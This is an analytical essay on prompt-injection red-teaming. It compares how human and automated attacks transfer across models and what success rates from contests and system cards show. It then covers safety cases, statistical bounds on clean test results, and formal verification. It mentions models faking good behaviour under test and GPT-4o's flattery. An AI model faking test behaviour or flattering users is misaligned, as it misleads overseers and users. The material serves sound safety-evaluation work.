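Researchers can also ask whether a model trained to resist automated attacks will resist attacks from people. This needs separate evidence, because training a new model on attacks that each work on only one model could still help it resist attacks in general.

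### Attacks that people wrote

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the largest contest with published transfer results. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers then replayed attacks that had worked on one model against the others. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, puts the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to share weaknesses.

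The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario succeeded in close to 100% on most models.

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the late 2025 contest, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them on the same models and two others. The table gives the share of replayed attacks that worked.

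| Model the attack first worked on | Attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues think this points to "qualitatively different failure modes", but a difference in strength alone could produce the same pattern. If an attack worked whenever its strength exceeded the model's resistance, an attack that worked on the most resistant model would work on all the others, and one that only just worked on the weakest model would work on no others. The weaknesses shared by models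 from one developer are harder to explain this way, because they suggest that two models can be equally robust overall but vulnerable to different attacks.

Chance also affects these rates, because Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model. Many attacks failed even when rerun on the model they had originally broken, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works only half the time on its original target will often fail on a second model by chance, so a transfer rate of 44% may be nearly as high as the success rate on the original model.

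There is also a bias in the other direction, because participants could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Some attacks were therefore probably developed on several models from the start.

### Attacks that machines made

Early automated attacks used optimisation to search for strings of text that would break a particular model. Wallace and colleagues note that these methods often needed many queries and access to the model's internal workings, and that the results transferred poorly to new models or settings. These early methods are a poor guide to attackers such as GPT-Red, which are language models themselves.

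Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then replayed the attacks it had found against each model on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer. The researchers consider this a good result because it shows the variety they had hoped to get from training against many targets.

GPT-Red was rewarded for breaking the model it was attacking, so it gained nothing extra if an attack also worked on other models. People in the 2025 contests had more reason to look for attacks that transferred. The larger contest gave some of its prizes for the total number of successful attacks, so an attack that worked on many models was worth more. These different rewards may explain the difference in transfer.

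In another test, Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run on GPT models that were not part of that training, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Machine-made attacks can therefore carry over to older models from the same developer, much as human attacks on robust models carried over to weaker ones. Wallace and colleagues do not report replaying GPT-Red's attacks on other developers' models.

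An attacker's skill can transfer to other models even if its existing attacks do not. In a smaller experiment, attackers from late in training were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defending model. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others. GPT-Red can also write a new attack for each model it targets, as a person can, so a low transfer rate for its old attacks matters little.

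### Comparing the two sources

No published study seems to have collected human and machine attacks on one model and then tried both on the same set of other models. Nasr and colleagues gave people and an automated search the same scenarios, but they compared success rates, not whether the attacks worked on other models.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanied the model. It covers attacks that people wrote for a contest in early 2026 and attacks from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. For the coding tests, Shade trained against earlier models and then attacked the new ones in the same scenarios. The results below are for models with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards.

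| Model | Human attacks: success within 15 tries | Shade, coding: success per attempt | Shade, computer use: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% |

Sonnet 5 was the weakest of the four against human attacks. Against Shade, it was the strongest in coding but third in computer use, where an agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The change in order might mean that people and machines exploit different weaknesses, but the type of task could also explain it, because the human attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools together. Shade is also not purely automated, because Gray Swan uses insights from people to improve it.

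We can't tell whether the failures people find transfer to other systems better than the failures automated testing finds. A fair comparison would start with human and automated attacks on the same model in the same scenarios, then replay each attack several times on that model and on other models. It would also have to make transfer an equally important goal for both kinds of attack.

### Training on machine attacks

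Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, including the weaker half of one set. For testing, they held back the stronger half of that set, some whole datasets, and all the scenarios in which the model works as a coding agent. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, with a high of 89%.

It did better on the replayed human attacks from 2025, all of which failed. They came from scenarios in which the model used outside software tools. The automated grader had counted one attack as a success, but a person checked it and found the grader was wrong.

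This result fits the view that people and machines exploit many of the same weaknesses. However, GPT-5.6 probably differed from earlier models in other ways, and Wallace and colleagues do not compare it with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also had some of the human attacks, because Gray Swan gave each developer the ones that targeted its own models. Wallace and colleagues say the human attacks were held out from training, but GPT-5.6 may still have learned about similar ones from other sources.

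A controlled experiment on a smaller model gives better evidence that the training itself helps. The researchers trained the model against three kinds of attacker, and it became most robust when the attacker was also learning. But they measured robustness mainly with machine-generated attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the training protects against human attackers.

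There is less evidence about whether training without strong automated attacks protects a model against them. GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training, but that training did not include attacks from a strong automated attacker. In one class of direct prompt injection, it resisted only 5.2% of GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. People had used the same broad class of attack in contests, so this was not a weakness that only a machine could find.

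### Why replaying old attacks is a weak test

A person attacking a new model can see how it responds and try something else, which a replayed attack can't do. This made a large difference in the late 2025 contest. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL had a success rate of 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, but people who attacked Opus 4.5 directly succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. A developer who tested it with only the replayed attacks might have thought it was almost immune.

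Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that models in a contest usually do worse on a benchmark made from that contest's attacks, because people often tailor an attack to one model. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not in the contests. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means nobody tailored the attacks to the models in the results. Likewise, nobody tailored the 2025 attacks to GPT-5.6.

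A stronger attacker can also reveal failures that replays miss. Human attacks from the first half of 2026 had a 4.8% chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 tries. In coding scenarios, the usual version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on the same model. After Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, its success rate rose to 90.93%. Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage that real attackers would rarely have. Even so, the low rates in the earlier tests did not show how often a better attacker could succeed.

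### Newer human attacks on GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 did worse when Gray Swan replayed more recent human attacks. The results, in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, cover 1,130 attacks from the early 2026 contest, in 28 new scenarios. A single attack on Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, succeeded 3.1% of the time. At least one of 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

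GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from 2025 but was still vulnerable to some from a few months later. Against these newer attacks, it did barely better than GPT-5.5, although Wallace and colleagues found that each new OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards was better at resisting GPT-Red. GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. These results suggest that training on machine attacks gave only partial protection against human ones.

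OpenAI tested three versions of GPT-5.6 against indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives through a tool or outside content. On average, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The order was reversed for the newer human attacks, where the chance of a success within 15 tries was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. If OpenAI trained all three on GPT-Red's attacks, the training may have made them similarly resistant to those attacks but not to human ones. But the differences in OpenAI's own tests are small and may not mean much.

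The scenarios could also explain the results. The newer attacks included computer use, in which the model reads images of a screen, and Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training with images. If 15 tries on Sol each had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38%, almost twice the actual figure. Sol's failures were therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios. If those scenarios mostly involved computer use, GPT-Red might have found the same failures with more practice at computer use, and the gap would have little to do with who wrote the attacks.

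Gray Swan had also chosen attacks that transferred well between models, so 20.0% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary human attacks. But these attacks were replayed, and people who could adapt to GPT-5.6 might have done better.

### Fresh attacks by people

People did attack GPT-5.6 directly before its release. OpenAI's system card reports that expert testers inside and outside the company looked for gaps in its safeguards using a range of approaches, while an automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. According to the security company Penligent, four private red-teaming organisations tested the model for more than a month from 3 June 2026, using human expertise and automated tools. Before launch, OpenAI fixed the problems they reported.

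These tests helped find and fix problems, but it is hard to tell from them how often people succeed, because the testers combined manual and automated methods and a list of fixed problems does not show how many attempts failed. Jailbreak tests also do not directly measure GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection, which its training with GPT-Red was mainly meant to improve.

A public contest would provide better evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes this point in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, arguing that contests are particularly useful for models that already resist known attacks. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week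 public bug bounty in which people attack working AI agents with prompt injection.

Neither the contests nor the bounty seems to have produced a public success rate for people attacking GPT-5.6 or its successors. Showing whether training on GPT-Red's attacks protects a model against people would also require testing an otherwise similar model trained without those attacks. If people succeeded equally often against both models, the protection seen in the 2025 replay would probably not extend to human attackers who can adapt.

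## Safety cases that rest on automated testing

Nobody can test a system on everything its users and attackers will try, so a developer who releases one has to argue from the test results that it will also be safe in untested cases. A safety case sets out that argument for others to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, under which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given environment". Good results in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of safety in another.

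### Claims, evidence and objections

A safety case starts from one broad claim. Its author breaks it into smaller claims, explains why they are enough to establish the broad one, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then raise objections, and the author has to answer them or weaken the claim.

For the online shop, the broad claim might be that no customer can use a discount code twice. This follows if every route to payment goes through the software that counts discounts, and if that software always rejects a second use. An automated test can support the second condition by submitting used codes thousands of times. A reviewer might object that the test sends one request at a time, whereas Stripe's first repair failed when several requests arrived almost together. More tests of the same sort would not answer this objection or show that every route to payment goes through the counting software.

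*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends five steps for developers who protect a model against misuse: state what the safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The evidence can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks by AI. The Institute also wants outsiders to gather the evidence or review it. A developer could follow all five steps and still rely mainly on automated tests, as long as it could justify that choice.

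### A published example

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a safety case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse, filtering requests and replies, and banning accounts. The broad claim is that expected harm stays below a set threshold, and it depends on claims such as these:

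| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| The test requests resemble those that such novices would make | Experts' assessment |
| The testers are more skilled on average than the novices, with similar resources and strong incentives | Hiring criteria and large payments for success |
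| The model behaves in tests as it would in use | Reasons to think that faked good behaviour is unlikely in this case |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policies |

Paid testers try to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. Suppose a novice needs answers to 40 requests and can use two answers a day, so the work would take 20 days with an assistant that has no safeguards. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 50 days as after 20 days without safeguards, and some novices will give up before day 50.

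Clymer and colleagues combine this delay with estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do. This gives the expected harm, which the developer compares with the harm expected if the assistant did not exist. They call this a toy model and warn that its inputs are highly uncertain.

The attackers in this example are people. Clymer and colleagues recommend both skilled contractors and participants in a public bounty, because a varied group will explore more ways around the safeguards. The contractors should not own shares in the company, since they would then profit from a release.

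A developer could replace some of these people with an automated attacker such as GPT-Red, which does not get bored and has no financial stake in the outcome. Comparing GPT-Red's results with those of human attackers would help show that it is at least as skilled as a novice. But the comparison would not help show that the test requests resemble real ones, because experts would still have to write them. If the experts leave out a type of harm, neither people nor GPT-Red will test for it.

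Clymer and colleagues accept that a representative set of tasks is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing with tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless ones. If testers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get it with harder ones. This is a reasonable way to cover variations on a known harm, but it would not reveal a different kind of harm.

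### How developers divided the work in 2026

In the testing described in the 2026 system cards for models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, people supplied many of the attacks, and machines did much of the searching, replaying and scoring. OpenAI's count of GPU hours measures the effort it put into its automated search for jailbreaks, but not which kinds of failure the search could have found. To decide how far to trust an automated search that found no failures, a reviewer would also need to know how many of the failures that human testers found it had missed.

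Anthropic divides the work differently when it looks for bugs in open-source software. Its models search for vulnerabilities, and outside security firms check the findings before Anthropic reports them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of 629 that developers had patched. The firms' checks cannot reveal bugs that the models missed. In an earlier search, Anthropic concentrated on memory corruption because such bugs are relatively easy to confirm. Finding many memory bugs does not show that the same software has few logic bugs.

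### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a tool makes *n* independent tries and finds no failures. If each try has a probability *p* of revealing a failure, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. After 10,000 clean tries, it is 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. At this rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could have 3,000 failures daily. To support a claim of one failure in a million, a developer would need about three million clean tries.

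The bound applies only to inputs like the ones the tool tried. Suppose a share *q* of real use belongs to a class that the tool never produces, such as conversations in a language missing from the tests. The tests provide no information about this class, so in the worst case every use in it fails. The upper bound for all use is then

(1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*

| Clean tries | Bound if the tool covers all real use | Bound if it never produces 0.1% of real use |
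|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00103 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.001003 |

With 10,000 tests, an untested class that makes up only one use in 1,000 raises the bound more than fourfold, to 0.0013. Running 100 times as many tests lowers it only to 0.001003, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the untested class.

Assuming that every untested use fails is usually too pessimistic. If the developer had good reason to think that at most 10% of the untested uses fail, the last term would be 0.1 × *q*, and the bound after 10,000 tries would fall to about 0.0004. But the developer would have to get that reason from something other than the automated test.

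A tool can also trigger failures without detecting them. If an automated judge detects 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), or 0.000375 after 10,000 tries. If it detects only 1%, the bound is 0.03. For a failure that the judge never detects, a clean result provides no upper bound.

### Tries that resemble one another

Automated tries are rarely independent. A tool might create 10,000 inputs by making 100 variations on each of 100 starting prompts. If all the variations on a prompt succeed or fail together, the tool has in effect tried only 100 inputs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent tries.

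Most cases are less extreme. A common correction from survey statistics divides the number of tries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations on each prompt and *ρ* measures how strongly their results are correlated. With *m* = 100 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, 10,000 tries give about as much information as 917 independent ones. The upper bound rises to roughly 0.0033, about 11 times the simple figure. If a developer reports the number of tries without saying how the tool generated them, a reviewer can't make this correction.

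Rerunning a test after a repair creates a similar problem. Suppose a tool finds 20 failures in 10,000 tries, and the developer trains the model until it passes all 10,000. The second run finds no failures because the developer trained the model to pass those inputs. To use the 3/*n* bound, the developer would need to test 10,000 new inputs.

The bound is also a poor measure of the danger from attackers, who don't choose inputs at random. If one input in a billion defeats a safeguard and somebody publishes it, every attacker can use it. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. An automated attacker can help measure this, but if it fails after a long search, that shows only that the safeguards resist attackers who search in a similar way.

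### Combining human and automated evidence

Using several methods can shrink the untested class. If each of two tools never produces 0.1% of real use, and their gaps are unrelated, only about one use in a million falls into both gaps. If both tools' goals come from the same list of harms, they may have the same gap, in which case adding the second tool leaves *q* at 0.1%. This is the covariance problem that Littlewood and colleagues described. A safety case should therefore explain why its methods are likely to miss different failures, not just state how many methods were used.

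A developer can also hold back some human testers until automated testing finds no failures. If these testers then find one, the developer learns that the automated result was misleading and what kind of failure the tool missed. If 60 independent test sessions find nothing, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the chance that another session would find a failure. This bound applies only to similar testers with a similar amount of time.

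This check works only if the developer hasn't already trained the model on the testers' attacks. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer trains on these attacks only through the routine patching that also runs after release. Old attacks are a weak substitute for new testers, as the replays on GPT-5.6 showed.

Developers can turn failures that people find into automated tests that run on every later model, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. To learn more from rare finds, Clymer and colleagues suggest that when a tester gets past the safeguards, the developer should create variations on the attack and give them to different testers. The developer can then measure how well its patching handles a group of related attacks, even if testers seldom find a new one. But neither kind of test will catch an unrelated failure that nobody has found.

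Reports from deployment can reveal such failures because real users supply inputs that the testers never thought of. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of including it, but it will occur about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. If one in a hundred affected users reports it, the first report will arrive after about ten days on average.

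About 100 users will have experienced the failure by then, so this method is unsuitable when a single failure would be a disaster. It also misses failures that users don't recognise or don't mind, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Testers can also keep working after release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a bounty for jailbreaks as one way to get a continuous signal of risk. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that promises to respond within a month. To see whether this is fast enough, they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the expected harm took three months to exceed the threshold.

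That margin exists because Clymer and colleagues assume a novice needs weeks or months to cause large-scale harm. A month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, a problem they leave open. The calculation also assumes that testers notice the failure at once. If attackers had been using it secretly for two months, the developer would have no time to spare.

### Is human testing too weak to help?

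A developer could object that human testing is too small and uneven to provide much evidence for a safety case. If testers find nothing in 20 sessions, the upper bound on their success rate per session is still about 14%. Results also depend on who does the testing, as they did on the university network. Nobody can rerun a human test exactly, either, because the testers remember what they tried last time.

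People who can review the tools' findings are also in short supply. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic blamed a shortage of reviewers for the backlog of unchecked findings from Claude Mythos Preview. By 22 May 2026, software maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes. If people can't keep up with these findings, asking them to search for failures the tools missed will add to the delay.

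These are good reasons not to use people to estimate the overall failure rate, since tools can do that more cheaply. But a small number of human tests can be very useful if they cover the class that the tool never produces. Suppose people run 300 independent tests in the untested class from the earlier example and find no failures. The upper bound on that class's failure rate falls from 100% to 1%, and the bound for all use falls from 0.0013 to about 0.00031. (Each of the two separate bounds holds with 95% confidence, so the combined figure holds with at least 90%.) By comparison, a million automated tries left the bound for all use at 0.001003.

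Variation between testers' results matters less if the developer reports it. Clymer and colleagues record a separate curve for each tester before combining the curves, so a reviewer can see whether one unusually good tester produced most of the successes. Developers can also save the testers' inputs and replay them. Exact repetition also has a drawback, because an automated test that leaves out a class of inputs will leave it out every time.

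The calculation with 300 tests is seriously limited because someone must already know that the untested class exists, and roughly how common it is, before people can test it. A developer can find some missing classes by comparing real conversations with its test inputs. For a class that neither the tools nor the people have identified, *q* is unknown and cannot be calculated.

### Proof as an alternative

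A formal proof can avoid the sampling problem because it can cover every input at once. In formal verification, someone describes a program and a property mathematically, then proves that the program always has that property. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. This work used to be extremely slow. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Experts took years to prove that it does exactly what its specification requires. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone.

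Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used Claude to write the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 places where fuzz tests pass data into 123 libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

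Each fuzz test checked that the program handled its input without crashing. Anthropic and Theorem turned this into a property for Claude to prove: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs are about the instructions that a RISC-V processor runs, so a mistake by the compiler in translating source code into those instructions can't invalidate them.

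According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, or around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. The core of the proof checker Rocq then checked those lines. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects any step that doesn't follow.

For these 239 entry points, the 3/*n* bound is no longer needed, because no input within the stated limits can cause the specified failures, including inputs that no fuzzer would produce. OpenNET reports that during the project Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the library libexpat. A fuzzer could have detected the overflow if it had tried the right input, so this was a difference in degree.

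### Where the guarantee stops

The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a program without these faults can still do the wrong thing. If a shop's program lets customers apply the same discount code until their goods are free, it still exits normally every time, so a proof of this kind could be completely correct and miss the fault. EconoTimes makes the same point about the 123 libraries, which may have other bugs. The proofs cover every input, but because the project took its properties from fuzz tests, they have the same limited oracle as a fuzzer and cannot recognise every failure.

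The guarantee is also limited to the functions that the chosen fuzz tests call. It assumes that the program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. It therefore doesn't cover bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. Where Claude had to patch a library before proving the property, the proof would not protect anyone still using the unpatched version.

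Later work has reduced one of these limits. Most PCs and many servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. More such proofs would extend the guarantee to more computers, but each would still cover only the stated property.

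Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and argues that people should say which properties they have verified and what they have assumed. These assumptions include the models of the processor and Linux, which Keles thinks also need checking. Well-known verified systems have had bugs even after years of expert review. Keles adds that a bug report is much easier to check than a claim about all possible inputs, because anyone can run the reported input and see what happens.

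Developers can prove more than the absence of crashes when they have a precise specification. OpenNET reports that Claude was also used to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. The shop's developers could try to prove in the same way that their code follows the discount rule, but they would first have to think of the rule.

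The claim to be proved must also be stated correctly. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a language model had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3² × 5 = 45. The model specified that *x* was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement carefully would see that it was useless.

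A formal model can also describe the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used data store, it largely reproduced the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd is based on. Tolmach and Klaus report that leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax in such tasks but only about 46% on matching the real code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this risk by analysing the compiled programs directly and taking the properties from existing tests.

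For a chatbot, the main difficulty is defining the property to be proved. Keles argues that correctness is harder to define in the parts of a system closest to its users, where tastes and demands vary. Developers can prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that checks an agent's permissions before it deletes a file, but they would have to test whether the agent makes sensible decisions within those permissions.
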